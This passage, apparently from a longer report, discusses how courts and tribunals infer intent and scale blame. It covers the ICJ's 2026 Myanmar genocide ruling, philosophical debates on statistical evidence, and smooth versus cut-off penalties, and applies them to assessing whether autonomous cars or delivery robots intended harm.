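The first proposal is sensible as long as the court also considers the innocent explanations together. Otherwise, the verdict could depend on how finely somebody divides them up, which it shouldn't. Suppose there is an 85 per cent probability that a driver was aiming at a pedestrian, and five innocent explanations have a probability of 3 per cent each. A court might discard each of the five as too unlikely to be reasonable and conclude that intent was the only reasonable inference, even though there was a 15 per cent chance that one of them was true.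 If the same 15 per cent belonged to a single explanation, such as brake failure, the court would probably consider it reasonable and find no intent.

### *The Gambia v. Myanmar*

On 19 November 2026 the ICJ decided by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya during military operations in 2017. The court had never before held a state responsible for committing genocide. In 2007 it had found that Bosnian Serb forces committed genocide at Srebrenica, but it did not attribute their acts to Serbia.

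According to the law firm Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026), the court kept the "only reasonable inference" test and still required "fully conclusive" evidence, but it did not insist on first identifying a rigid pattern of conduct. It considered the military's conduct in 2017 together with long-standing discrimination, military-sponsored hate speech, earlier operations and the resettlement of Rohingya land. This is close to the six states' third proposal. The court applied the test to the whole body of evidence, so Akin's account gives no sign that it accepted their second.

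Myanmar had offered three other explanations: fighting an insurgency, displacing the Rohingya by force and punishing them collectively. Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026) notes that the court accepted that an armed group had attacked Myanmar's security forces. But the judges concluded that none of the three explanations reasonably accounted for all the evidence, and that an intention to destroy a group can exist alongside a military aim. A state can therefore defeat the inference of such an intention only if it is reasonable to think that all its aims were different ones. Similarly, a driver may be late for work and also want to hit a pedestrian, and proving that she was late would not disprove that she wanted to hit him.

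Myanmar also controlled much of the relevant evidence and had not cooperated with investigators. Aceris Law explains that the court therefore drew inferences more freely about matters largely or exclusively within Myanmar's knowledge, but did not require Myanmar to disprove genocide. A tribunal could treat a carmaker that withheld its logs similarly.

The six dissenting judges thought the majority had not excluded every reasonable alternative. *Myanmar Genocide Ruling Challenges Israel’s Defence of Its War in Gaza* (2026) identifies expulsion and collective punishment as two alternatives they considered still possible. According to Akin, they also objected that the majority had weakened the threshold by accumulating contextual material.

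Commentators disagree about whether the threshold moved. The criminologist Mark Kersten says that "the standard did not change". Weiss (2026), in *‘Completely incoherent’*, quotes the legal scholar Yuval Shany as saying that the bar is formally the same but that "it has become easier to prove genocide". These views are compatible because the wording of the test stayed the same, but its effect also depends on which evidence the court considers and which alternatives it regards as reasonable. Similarly, changing the scenarios or the comparison set can alter the verdict on a car even if every threshold stays the same.

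The dissenters' objection is strongest for evidence that fits the alternatives equally well. A government that wanted only to expel the Rohingya might also have discriminated against them and spread hatred, so these facts do little to distinguish an intent to expel from an intent to destroy. Attacks on people who were already fleeing are harder to explain as an effort to make them leave. The majority relied partly on such attacks, and Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026) reports that the majority thought the scale and methods of the violence went beyond what an intention to punish could explain. Six of the fifteen judges who voted thought this was not enough to exclude every reasonable alternative.

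Myanmar cannot appeal the ruling, as Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026) explains. The ruling holds the state responsible but does not convict any individual. Myanmar has two years to report to the court on its steps toward restitution, and the court will decide the amount of any compensation in a later phase.

South Africa's case against Israel over Gaza raises the same question of how to infer intent when a state says it was pursuing a military objective. Israel denies committing genocide, and the court has not ruled on the merits. Mail & Guardian reports that the last written submission now scheduled is due on 22 May 2029.

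## Whether a high enough number justifies blame

The error-cost rule allows a finding of intent whenever intent is probable enough. Some philosophers think no probability is enough by itself to justify blame, because the kind of evidence behind it also matters.

In 1941 a bus forced a driver in Winthrop, Massachusetts, to swerve into a parked car, and did not stop. She couldn't identify the bus, but it probably belonged to Rapid Transit, which ran the only regular line on that street. She sued the company and lost. The state's highest court said that "mathematical chances" in her favour were not enough. Smith (2018), in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, finds this puzzling, because the civil standard seems to require only that a claim be more likely true than false.

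The philosopher Lara Buchak (2014), in *Belief, Credence, and Norms*, compares two invented cases. In the first, a blue bus hits a woman's car at night, and the only evidence about who owns the bus is that the Blue Bus Company operates 80 per cent of the blue buses in the city. In the second, a green bus hits the car. Two companies each operate half of the green buses, and a witness who is right 75 per cent of the time says the bus belonged to the Green Bus Company.

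The probability that the company's bus hit the car is 0.8 for the Blue Bus Company and 0.75 for the Green Bus Company. Yet most courts would refuse to hold the Blue Bus Company liable, while Buchak expects that a court could find against the Green Bus Company. No probability threshold can produce both results, because 0.8 meets any threshold that 0.75 meets.

Buchak finds the same pattern outside court. You return to a room and find that someone has stolen your phone. Only Jake and Barbara were there, and you know nothing about them except their sex. Suppose men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones. The probability that Jake took it is then 10/11, or 91 per cent. If you had to bet, you should bet on Jake, but Buchak thinks you shouldn't believe that he did it, and Jake could fairly complain if you accused him. Now suppose instead that men and women are equally likely to steal,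 and a witness who is right 90 per cent of the time saw Jake take the phone. You could then believe that he took it, although the probability is slightly lower.

### Belief and confidence

Buchak argues that you should blame a person only if you believe that they did wrong, and that belief is different from a high degree of confidence. Someone who believes that Jake took the phone has ruled out Barbara. If Barbara turns out to be the thief, that person was wrong, whereas someone who was only 91 per cent confident in Jake's guilt had left room for this outcome.

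A person can even become more confident of something while ceasing to believe it. Buchak imagines a game-show contestant, Kelly, who believes she won't win because a rival who hates her will choose the winner. She is 95 per cent confident of this. Then she learns that a fair lottery with 100 tickets will decide instead. Her confidence that she won't win rises to 99 per cent, but she now believes only that she almost certainly won't.

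Whether blame requires belief depends partly on what blame is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) describes theories that treat blame as a judgement about the wrongdoer, an emotion such as resentment, a judgement combined with a desire or a change of attitude, or whatever serves a certain function, such as protest. If blame is a judgement that someone did wrong, it includes that belief. Buchak takes blame to be an emotion, but suggests that resentment may partly consist in seeing its target as guilty. It's less obvious that protest requires belief.

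In *Situational Dependence and Blame's Arrow*, Isserow (2024) considers the similar idea that blame can open a conversation and so might require only some reason for suspicion. She answers that if you have weak evidence that a friend gave away your secret, you should ask her about it rather than accuse her. This answer is even more convincing for a tribunal, which can hold an inquiry without announcing that anyone intended harm.

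Isserow thinks that the belief behind blame must be justified, or perhaps amount to knowledge, and that people often don't meet this standard because they overlook excuses. In one study she cites, people who imagined someone else having a car accident tended to blame the driver whether the driving conditions were good or bad. When they imagined having the accident themselves, they were more likely to blame bad conditions. The intention quotient avoids part of this bias because it compares what the car did with what other cars could have done on the same slippery road. It still wouldn't account for an excusing fault inside the car, such as a camera that misreads speed signs.

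### Resenting a colleague because everyone gossips

In *Statistical Resentment*, Enoch and Spectre imagine a workplace where almost everyone badmouths colleagues behind their backs. It would be ridiculous to resent a particular colleague for badmouthing you just because almost everyone does it. It would be reasonable to resent her if a reliable colleague told you what she had said, even if that report made her guilt no more probable than the statistic did. Enoch and Spectre test several explanations for the difference.

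One explanation for why statistics alone can't justify blame is that resenting an innocent person is a serious matter, so it requires especially good evidence. But this doesn't explain why very strong statistics can't be good enough. It also doesn't apply to praise. Suppose most analytic philosophers have the courage to speak truth to power. Praising one of them for courage on that basis alone seems just as odd, although the stakes are lower and the praise wrongs nobody.

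Another possibility is that you usually know much more about a colleague than the office average. If you have worked with her for years, what you know may already include any information the average provides, so counting the average as well would be a mistake. Statisticians say that the richer evidence "screens off" the poorer. This is often true, but you may know nothing about a stranger except that he cut in front of you in a queue, and statistics about queue-jumping would still be a poor reason to resent him.

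Enoch and Spectre point out that a rate of 90 per cent gives this colleague a 90 per cent probability of gossiping only if she is typical of the group or you picked her at random. They also ask why someone would look up gossip statistics without inquiring further. Neither point covers every case. You might come across the figure in a report you had to read while on holiday without an internet connection. You would have done nothing wrong in gathering the evidence, but the resentment would still seem unjustified.

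They conclude that each of the last three explanations is right about some cases and that the best available account is "somewhat messy". They are also willing to accept that statistics may justify resentment in a few cases, perhaps including some involving DNA evidence.

This modest conclusion makes it harder to insist that no probability could ever justify blame, since nobody has fully explained why that would be so. But the partial explanations are useful to an investigator. A manufacturer's record applies to its latest program only if that program is typical of the ones it has released. And an investigator who has the program and could test it has little excuse for relying on the manufacturer's record instead.

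### Whether the evidence would differ if the agent were innocent

Much of the debate concerns sensitivity. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) defines a belief as sensitive if the person most probably wouldn't have held it had it been false.

Two lottery tickets illustrate the difference between sensitive and insensitive beliefs. The first had a one-in-a-million chance of winning. The draw has taken place, but you haven't seen the result. Because of the odds, you believe that the ticket lost. You would believe the same if it had won, so your belief is insensitive. The second ticket had a one-in-a-thousand chance, and a newspaper has printed different winning numbers. Allowing for misprints, the probability that this ticket won is also one in a million. But if it had won, the newspaper would probably have printed its numbers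 and you would have believed that it won, so this belief is sensitive. Most people would say you know that the second ticket lost, but not that the first did.

The same test separates the two bus cases. If another company's bus had hit the woman, the Blue Bus Company would still operate 80 per cent of the blue buses, but the witness in the other case would probably have named a different company. Like the company's share of the buses, Jake's sex would be the same whether or not he took the phone.

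A finding based on the intention quotient can pass this test. In the car study, the method found intent in the opportunistic hitter but not in the cautious driver or the reckless one. If the hitter's designers had not made it aim at people, they might have built something like one of those two drivers instead.

The test can miss other explanations because it covers only what would most probably have been true if the finding were false. Suppose a car deliberately speeds wherever the limit is 30. If its makers hadn't wanted that, they would probably have built a car that kept to the limit, so a finding that it speeds on purpose is sensitive. But an investigator could reach that finding without checking for a vision fault that would have produced the same behaviour.

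Enoch and colleagues defend the law's suspicion of statistics by its effect on incentives, and don't think courts should value sensitivity for its own sake. If a court would hold a company liable because of its market share, however its drivers behaved, careful driving would do little to protect the company. This argument works well for software. A developer has less reason to make a program safe if a tribunal will judge it by the industry's record. Using the quotient would preserve more of that incentive, because a safer program would usually get a lower one.

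### Knowledge and the need to explain a mistake

Some philosophers hold that a court should convict only if it would know that the defendant was guilty. This would explain why lottery odds, or a company's share of the buses, are not enough. Enoch and Spectre doubt that knowledge explains the whole pattern. You may know that a colleague will badmouth you next week, but it would be strange to resent her before she does. And you can reasonably believe that your close friends don't have the same four-digit PIN as you, even though your only evidence is statistical.

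Their point about next week's gossip matters for counterfactual scenarios, which describe collisions that never happened. A tribunal that blamed a developer for those collisions would be blaming it for harm its car did not cause. The tribunal can use the scenarios only as evidence of what the car was aiming at in the actual collision.

Knowledge is also a difficult standard to apply, because a tribunal can't check whether it knows something except by checking its evidence. Requiring knowledge would still rule out blame in some cases. In group A of the invented test, an agent with a high quotient had a 52 per cent probability of intending harm, and nobody would say that a tribunal knew such an agent was guilty.

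Smith proposes a standard based on what is normal, in a sense unrelated to frequency. Suppose 100 people carry televisions out of a shop during a riot, and the till shows that only one of them paid. The police stop Joe, one of the 100. He is 99 per cent likely to have stolen his television, but Smith thinks that convicting him would seriously wrong him.

If Joe turned out to be the one who paid, nothing would need explaining, since somebody had to be. But if a witness swore she saw him steal the television and he hadn't, something must have gone wrong. She might have lied or been mistaken, or someone might have framed him. In *The Foundations of Criminal Law Epistemology*, Ross (2022) describes this kind of normality by asking whether an exception would need a "special explanation". Philosophers say that evidence gives a conclusion normic support if the conclusion could be false only when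 something abnormal had happened.

The hitter's quotient rose as the scenarios gave it more control over whether it hit the pedestrian. If the car was not trying to hit her, that rise would need an explanation, perhaps a software fault or an error in the model. But an indifferent car can also score high in scenarios with inattentive pedestrians, and its indifference would be enough to explain that score. So whether a high quotient gives normal support to a finding of intent depends on which scenarios the investigator chose.

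The table applies the sensitivity and normal-support tests to different kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Would it probably differ if the agent were innocent? | Would a mistake need explaining? |
|---|---|---|
| The company operates 80% of the blue buses | No | No |
| A witness names the company | Yes | Yes |
| 95% of the manufacturer's programs seek harm | No | No |
| The car has a high quotient across varied scenarios | Usually | Usually |

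Neither test replaces a threshold. Ross points out that a failure can call for an explanation even if such failures are fairly common, as when an old car breaks down. Evidence could therefore give normal support to a finding that had a substantial chance of being wrong. As Ross understands them, philosophers who defend these tests want courts to apply them in addition to the usual standard of proof.

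### The reply from those who keep probabilities

Requiring sensitivity or normal support as well as a high probability can let many guilty people go free. Ross describes a prison yard where 99 of 100 prisoners attack a guard, and nobody can tell which prisoner stayed out of it. Each prisoner is 99 per cent likely to be guilty, but the evidence against each is only statistical, so a court with either requirement would have to acquit all 100. It would free 99 guilty people to spare one innocent person, compared with ten under Blackstone's ratio.

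Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2021), in *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, describe this kind of preference as fetishism. They ask how many more assaults and murders people would accept just so that verdicts could count as knowledge. Ross replies that an extra requirement for conviction shouldn't produce more false convictions, but concedes that it will sometimes let guilty people go free. He still thinks the requirement can be justified, because a criminal court holds people to account and society has to be able to accept its judgements as legitimate.

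Someone who wants to keep the error-cost rule could instead say that the unfairness of statistical blame makes a false finding worse. Counting a false finding based only on statistics as a hundred times as bad as a missed one, instead of ten times, would raise the required probability from 0.91 to 0.99. Buchak objects that a strong enough statistic would then justify blame. She thinks statistics alone never do, even if 99.9 per cent of people like you steal. But she admits that accepting such a rule might not change ordinary judgements very radically.

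Buchak accepts the use of statistics in some decisions that affect others. She imagines a doctor choosing between two drugs, one of which works better for people with a condition that is common in the patient's social group. She thinks the doctor should take the group into account. But a police officer who knows that drivers from a certain group are more often impaired on a stretch of road should not stop them more often, even if doing so would prevent accidents. Buchak argues that the cases differ because the officer's action implies a judgement of the drivers' characters and the doctor's doesn't imply one of the patient's.

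A regulator who suspends a program because of its manufacturer's record is closer to the doctor, as long as the order doesn't accuse anyone. Judging a car by its group doesn't wrong the car either. Enoch and Spectre don't object to choosing a car because cars from the same part of the world tend to be fuel-efficient, but they do object to choosing a classmate for a maths assignment by her ethnicity. A finding of intent differs from a suspension or a purchase because the blame falls on the people who made the car.

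The prison case is difficult because no better evidence exists. Investigators with access to a car's software can usually get better evidence by running it, so requiring evidence about the car itself would seldom lead them to clear a dangerous program.

### The base rate behind the quotient

The intention quotient depends on the agent's own policy and on how the agent would act under that policy in other circumstances, so it is not a group statistic. But converting the quotient into a probability of intent requires a base rate, which is the kind of evidence that Buchak thinks can't justify blame.

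Suppose three delivery robots each have a 90 per cent probability of intending harm.

| Robot | Base rate for robots of its kind | Likelihood ratio of its own behaviour | Probability of intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 1 | 90% |
| Second | 50% | 9 | 90% |
| Third | 10% | 81 | 90% |

A finding against the first robot would be like a verdict against the Blue Bus Company, because the robot's own behaviour adds nothing to the evidence against it. The case against the third robot rests entirely on its behaviour, and that evidence had to outweigh a base rate in the robot's favour.

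Likelihood ratios also come from data on other agents, since researchers have to find out how often agents with and without the intent behave in a given way. This doesn't make them objectionable. Enoch and colleagues observe that a witness's reliability is also statistical. If she is right 70 per cent of the time, about 30 of every 100 buses she identifies will belong to someone other than the owner she names. But her testimony still depends on which bus she saw, just as the likelihood ratio depends on what this robot does.

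A tribunal that ignored base rates to avoid the problem would endanger innocent developers, because a low base rate protects them from a false finding of intent. When only 1 car in 10,000 was harm-seeking, a high score meant a probability of intent of about 0.2 per cent.

One solution would be to cap base rates at 50 per cent. A tribunal that applied Blackstone's ratio would then need a likelihood ratio of at least 10 from evidence about the robot itself, however bad its manufacturer's record.

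This rule would sometimes miss real intent. If 95 per cent of a manufacturer's programs were harm-seeking and the evidence about one of them had a likelihood ratio of 5, the probability of intent would be 99 per cent, but the tribunal could not find that the program intended harm. The regulator could still suspend it.

The rule also wouldn't satisfy everyone who objects to statistical blame. Enoch and Spectre imagine someone who works in both a law school where gossip is common and a philosophy department where it is rare. If the personal evidence against one colleague in each is equally weak, it seems wrong to resent only the law school colleague. Under the proposed rule, two robots could behave identically and get different verdicts because one belongs to a group with a lower base rate. That is unfair, but less unfair than condemning developers on evidence that is almost always misleading.

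### Comparing intent with its best competitor

A tribunal could ask whether intent is the best explanation of the evidence, instead of asking whether a score passes a cut-off. The legal scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo defend a theory of this kind, called relative plausibility. *Decision Theory, Relative Plausibility and the Criminal Standard of Proof* (Biedermann, Caruso and Kotsoglou, 2021) sets out its two versions. In a civil case, the side with the better explanation wins. In a criminal case, the court convicts only if the prosecution's explanation is plausible and there is no plausible explanation consistent with innocence. The criminal version resembles the International Court of Justice's requirement that intent be the only reasonable inference.

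The theory matches how lawyers argue, and it doesn't need numbers. But Dale Nance, another legal scholar, objects that calling an innocent explanation "plausible" doesn't specify how strong a doubt must be to count as reasonable. Biedermann and colleagues answer by treating each judgement of plausibility as a decision under uncertainty, which depends on probabilities and on how bad each mistake would be. This gives the theory a clear criterion, but it brings back the cut-off the theory seemed to avoid.

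Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, turns the comparison into a ratio. In a civil case the two kinds of error are equally bad, so the plaintiff should win if

probability of the plaintiff's story / probability of the defendant's story > 1

This differs from requiring a probability above 50 per cent, because the plaintiff's story has to be more probable than each rival story, not more probable than all of them combined. Suppose a plaintiff must show that the defendant was speeding and that the crash caused her neck injury. If each claim has a probability of 0.6 and the two are independent, her full story has a probability of only 0.36. She still wins, because the rival stories have probabilities of 0.24 (speeding, but an old injury), 0.24 (no speeding, but a new injury) and 0.16 (neither).

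Cheng argues that a civil case should start by treating both sides' stories as equally probable. The test is then a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is under each story. The Green Bus witness gives a ratio of 0.75 / 0.25, or 3. The Blue Bus Company's market share gives a ratio close to 1, because the company would operate about 80 per cent of the blue buses whether or not one of its buses hit the woman.

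This explains the different verdicts, but only because Cheng has already removed the base rate, which is the 80 per cent share itself. Cheng presents the equal starting odds as an account of what courts do, but accepts that they make courts less accurate, and illustrates this with a problem by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In a city where 85 per cent of cabs are green and 15 per cent are blue, a witness who is right 80 per cent of the time says that a blue cab caused an accident. The likelihood ratio is 4 in favour of blue, but the probability that the cab was blue is only 41 per cent.

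### A reckless driver under the comparative test

For a reckless driver, the most plausible alternative to intent is recklessness. The table uses invented figures for how often each kind of agent gets a middling or high quotient.

| Quotient | Harm-seeking | Reckless | Cautious | Ratio of intent to recklessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 to 0.60 | 5% | 40% | 2% | 0.125 |
| 0.75 or more | 70% | 10% | 1% | 7 |

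The reckless driver in the car study scored 0.53. At these rates, a reckless driver is eight times as likely to get such a score as one who intends harm, so the tribunal would reject intent. If it compared intent only with caution, it would accept intent.

The comparison can also include evidence that is lost in an average, such as whether the car reacts when an investigator moves the pedestrian. With a fixed cut-off, this evidence would matter only if it changed the quotient.

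The comparative test doesn't specify how much better the explanation has to be. A high score favours intent over recklessness by 7 to 1, which is enough for Cheng's civil test, where the ratio only has to exceed 1. For criminal cases, Cheng raises that threshold but does not calculate the new one, and suggests that jurors may rely on intuition. Allen and Pardo's criminal version would depend on whether recklessness was still plausible. It surely would be, since 37 per cent of the agents with high scores in group A were reckless.

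Base rates also remain a problem. If 1 car in 10,000 is harm-seeking and a quarter are reckless, a car with a high score is about 360 times as likely to be reckless as harm-seeking. A tribunal that treated the two explanations as equally likely before seeing the score would choose the wrong one almost every time.

The result can also depend on how broadly the tribunal defines the explanation competing with intent. Suppose a group contains 100 harm-seeking agents, 600 reckless ones and 1,300 cautious ones. By the rates in the table, 70, 60 and 13 of them will have high scores. Even with the base rates included, intent is more probable than either recklessness or caution alone, but its overall probability is only 49 per cent. Cheng would let a defendant combine stories that fall within the same legal element. The developer could therefore argue that the car wasn't aiming at anyone, which covers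 both recklessness and caution. With the base rates included, comparing intent with that combined story is equivalent to applying the 50 per cent rule.

Finally, the best explanation on the list may be false because the list omits the true one. A tribunal that never considered a vision fault could still judge that the car that misreads speed signs was speeding deliberately.

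## Scaling blame to the evidence instead of using one cut-off

Suppose another delivery robot injures someone in the city with the upper threshold of 0.9 and scores 0.90. Its developer pays the whole fine, say £1 million, while the developer of the robot that scored 0.88 pays nothing, although the evidence against the two robots is almost the same.

Kolber (2016), in *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law*, calls rules like this "bumpy", a term from his earlier article *Smooth and Bumpy Laws*. Under a bumpy rule, a gradual change in the facts sometimes makes no difference to the outcome and sometimes makes a very large one. In Arkansas, for example, someone who sells drugs within 1,000 feet of a school can get an extra ten years in prison, while someone who sells them 1,001 feet away gets no extra time. Under a smooth rule, the outcome changes gradually with the facts.

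In response to the common defense of such rules, that the law has to draw a line somewhere, Kolber argues that a line doesn't have to come with a large jump in punishment. A legislature could add one day in prison for each foot inside the boundary, so that a sale at the school gates would add nearly three years and a sale just inside the boundary would add a day.

Kolber (2021) points out in *Line Drawing in the Dark* that a smooth rule also does less damage when someone draws the line in the wrong place. Suppose the city charges developers £50,000 for each 0.01 by which a robot's score exceeds 0.80. The two developers would pay £400,000 and £500,000. If the city later decides it should have started charging at 0.82, each will have overpaid by £100,000. With a single cut-off, setting the threshold 0.02 too low could cost a developer the full £1 million. A no-verdict band doesn't remove the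 problem, because the outcome still jumps at each edge.

### Weak evidence and lesser fault

A court could sentence a driver to five years for two different reasons. It might be sure that she was reckless and think that her recklessness deserves five years, in which case the sentence may be exactly what she deserves. Or it might think there is a 50 per cent chance that she aimed at a pedestrian, which would deserve ten years, and a 50 per cent chance that she did nothing wrong. In that case the sentence is certain to be wrong by five years, and the court doesn't know whether it is too long or too short.

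Kolber objects to sudden jumps in how the law treats both fault and evidence. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person who kills while practically certain that death will result is guilty of murder. If she is slightly less certain, the offence is usually manslaughter, although she is only slightly less to blame. Similarly, a jury that is almost sure of guilt but has a reasonable doubt must acquit, while any certainty beyond the threshold for conviction normally does not increase the sentence.

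Plea bargains adjust punishment to the strength of the evidence more gradually than trials do. A defendant who faces a 50 per cent chance of a ten-year sentence might well accept five years. Yet after a trial, judges rarely halve a sentence because the verdict was close. Kolber finds it hard to see how justice could require both practices, but he doesn't claim to know which is right.

### How lesser offences already do it

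Teichman (2017) argues in *Convicting with Reasonable Doubt* that criminal law already scales punishment to the strength of the evidence. Legislatures create a lesser version of a serious offence by removing or replacing the element that is hardest to prove, and they give it a lower penalty. Jurors still have to be sure beyond a reasonable doubt, but only of facts that are easier to prove.

In Texas, driving with an open container of alcohol is a lesser offence than driving drunk, which carries at least 72 hours in custody. Having an open container may be harmless in itself, but it is easy to prove, and many drivers who do are probably drinking. Under US federal law, someone who supplies adulterated food faces up to one year in prison whatever their state of mind, and up to three years if prosecutors can prove an intent to defraud.

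Teichman thinks the lower grades of fault can work the same way. Few drivers who kill someone will admit that they saw the danger and ignored it. A conviction for negligence lets a court punish a driver who was probably reckless, even if nobody could prove it. The lower penalty then partly reflects the chance that she didn't notice the danger.

Teichman's account is hard to test, because a lower penalty for negligence also makes sense if negligent people are less to blame. He accepts that the two explanations often lead to the same penalties. The best evidence for his theory comes from offences such as carrying an open container of alcohol, where the conduct may do no harm and the law would otherwise have little reason to punish it. Even there, the scaling is rough, because the legislature fixes the discount for everyone who commits the lesser offence, however strong or weak the evidence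 of the more serious one.

Teichman and Kolber disagree about how smoothly the law as a whole scales punishment. In one case that Kolber describes, Edmund Staples rented an office above a bank, brought in drilling equipment and began to drill through the floor. He could have spent years in prison for attempted burglary, but would not have been guilty of it if a court had decided that he was still only preparing. Teichman replies that other offences fill the gap. Possessing burglary tools usually carries a minor penalty, and an attempt carries a larger one, often half the penalty for a completed burglary. He admits that some jumps in punishment remain, and that some crimes have no lesser offence for people who are still preparing.

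### Whether scaled penalties deter more

A single cut-off may fail to deter people who know how to stay below it. Teichman describes a wealthy banker whose dealings are so close to legitimate business that she never expects anyone to prove her guilt. A longer sentence won't deter her if she thinks the chance of conviction is zero. Similarly, a developer who could keep a harm-seeking robot's score at 0.89 would face no penalty under a threshold of 0.9, but would still face one under the sliding scale.

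The economist Henrik Lando offers another argument for scaling, but it is weaker than it looks. He argued that punishment deters more when it falls on people who are more likely to be guilty, so courts should give them longer sentences. Teichman illustrates this with the example of dividing ten years of prison between two equally common kinds of defendant, one 95 per cent likely to be guilty and the other 90 per cent.

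| Years for the 95% defendant | Years for the 90% defendant | Expected sanction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4.625 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.675 |
| 10 | 0 | 4.75 |

Scaling sentences to the evidence increases the expected sanction compared with equal sentences, but giving all ten years to the stronger case increases it further. The argument therefore ends up supporting a high cut-off.

Teichman also describes a different argument, from the legal scholar Talia Fisher. Prisoners gradually adapt to prison, so the tenth year hurts less than the first. A likely short sentence may therefore deter people more than an unlikely long one. Teichman points out that fines work the other way, because losing the last of your money hurts more than losing the first. But people who learn about risks from experience tend to underestimate rare events, and he thinks this is a reason to prefer mild, frequent penalties of every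 kind.

### Comparing the errors of full and partial punishment

Suppose that trying to run someone over carries ten years in prison, and a court thinks there is a 52 per cent probability that a driver tried to. For simplicity, assume that she deserves ten years if she tried and nothing if she didn't. The error is the difference in years between her sentence and the one she deserves.

| Sentence | Error if she intended it | Error if she did not | Expected error | Expected squared error |
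|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 5.2 | 52 |
| 5.2 years | 4.8 | 5.2 | 4.99 | 25 |
| 10 years | 0 | 10 | 4.8 | 48 |

Full punishment has the smallest expected error because it is exactly right slightly more than half the time, whereas the proportional sentence of 5.2 years is never right. If the errors are squared, an error of ten years counts four times as much as an error of five, and the proportional sentence has about half the expected error of the full one.

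The same pattern holds for other probabilities. If p is the probability of intent and s is the sentence in years, then

expected error = p × (10 − s) + (1 − p) × s = 10p + (1 − 2p) × s

When p is above 0.5, each extra year of punishment reduces the expected error, so the best sentence is ten years. When p is below 0.5, each extra year increases it, so the best sentence is zero. Minimising the expected error therefore leads to a single cut-off at 0.5. The expected squared error is

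p × (10 − s)² + (1 − p) × s²

which is smallest when s = 10p, so minimising it leads to punishment in proportion to the probability.

Both formulas treat a year of undeserved punishment as no worse than a year of deserved punishment that someone escapes. A court that followed Blackstone could multiply the errors made against innocent people by ten. With ordinary errors, it would then punish only when p exceeded 0.91, as under the error-cost rule. With squared errors, the best sentence would be

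s = 10p / (p + 10 × (1 − p))

The table shows the sentences in years that each rule would produce.

| Probability of intent | Cut-off at 0.5 | Cut-off at 0.91 | Proportional | Squared errors, tenfold weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.52 | 10 | 0 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 0 | 9.0 | 4.7 |
| 0.92 | 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 10 | 9.9 | 9.1 |

On the same evidence, a driver with a 52 per cent probability of intent could therefore get nothing, one year, about five years or ten years, depending on how the court counts its mistakes. A smooth penalty schedule removes the sudden jump, but someone still has to choose its shape.

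The right way to count mistakes may depend on the penalty. If ten undeserved years in prison are less than twice as bad as five, as Fisher's point about adaptation suggests, then squaring the errors is wrong for prison and a cut-off looks better. But a mistaken fine of £1 million could bankrupt a small developer that would survive ten mistaken fines of £100,000 spread over several years. The case for scaling penalties to limit large errors is therefore stronger for fines than for prison, the opposite of what Fisher's argument about deterrence implies.

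### Punishing innocent people a little

The main moral objection to proportional punishment is that courts would knowingly give many people a sentence nobody thinks they deserve. A driver who is 52 per cent likely to have intended harm would go free under a criminal threshold of 0.91, but would serve 5.2 years under proportional punishment. Every other driver with equally strong evidence against them would serve the same sentence, including the 48 in every 100 who didn't intend any harm.

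Proportional punishment also applies to people against whom there is hardly any evidence. Suppose the 2,000 agents in group A, 100 of whom intended harm, are all drivers, and those who did not intend harm deserve no punishment. The probability of intent was 52 per cent for the 134 drivers with high scores and 1.6 per cent for the rest.

| | Cut-off at 0.5 | Proportional |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence for a high score | 10 years | 5.2 years |
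| Sentence for any other score | None | About two months |
| Innocent drivers punished | 64 | 1,900 |
| Total years served by innocent drivers | 640 | 629 |
| Total years served by guilty drivers | 700 | 371 |

The innocent drivers serve about the same number of years in total under either rule, but proportional punishment spreads those years over all 1,900 of them, including 1,836 who would go unpunished under the cut-off. It also nearly halves the punishment of the guilty.

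Defenders of scaling can reply that every criminal court punishes some innocent people, and that ten years of undeserved imprisonment wrongs a person much more than two months does. Teichman draws on an argument by the legal scholar Daniel Epps, who accepts that the state must never punish innocent people intentionally. Since no court can avoid the risk of punishing them by mistake, Epps thinks the acceptable risk has to depend on the consequences. A judge who convicts on weaker evidence takes a larger risk, but still doesn't know that the defendant is innocent.

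That reply is convincing when the defendant is probably guilty, but much less so when the probability of guilt is 1.6 per cent and the judge can be almost sure that she is imprisoning an innocent person. A sensible compromise would be to scale penalties only above a fairly high minimum probability. Lando similarly proposes varying the penalty only above a certain threshold. The minimum would still be a cut-off, but crossing it would matter much less if the penalty started near zero there.

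Lesser offences make the same worry more serious, because a court may have to convict someone it knows to be blameless. Teichman's example is a butcher who takes every precaution but still sells bad meat. He suggests letting such defendants prove that they acted in good faith. Another possible reply is that people who behave suspiciously do a small wrong by making it harder for the police to find real criminals. This might justify a minor penalty for walking through a distant neighbourhood with a crowbar at three in the morning, but it wouldn't justify punishing a developer merely because its robot had a middling score, since a robot can get one by doing useful work in a crowded market.

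### Scaling to the degree of fault

In the previous example, drivers who didn't intend harm were counted as deserving no punishment, but 50 of the 64 such drivers with high scores were reckless. If recklessness deserves three years, the average deserved sentence among all 134 drivers with high scores is 6.3 years. A court that could identify the reckless drivers would do better to give them three years each than to give all 134 the average.

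Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, propose a way to measure how much an agent is to blame for an outcome. They compare what the agent did with each thing it could have done instead:

degree of blameworthiness = reduction in the probability of harm × (N − extra cost) / N

The reduction is how much less likely the harm would have been under the alternative, or zero if the alternative was no safer. The extra cost is how much more time, effort, danger or distress the alternative would have involved for the agent, or zero if it would have involved no more. N is a constant larger than the cost of any alternative, and a larger N gives costs less weight. The agent's overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest figure for any alternative.

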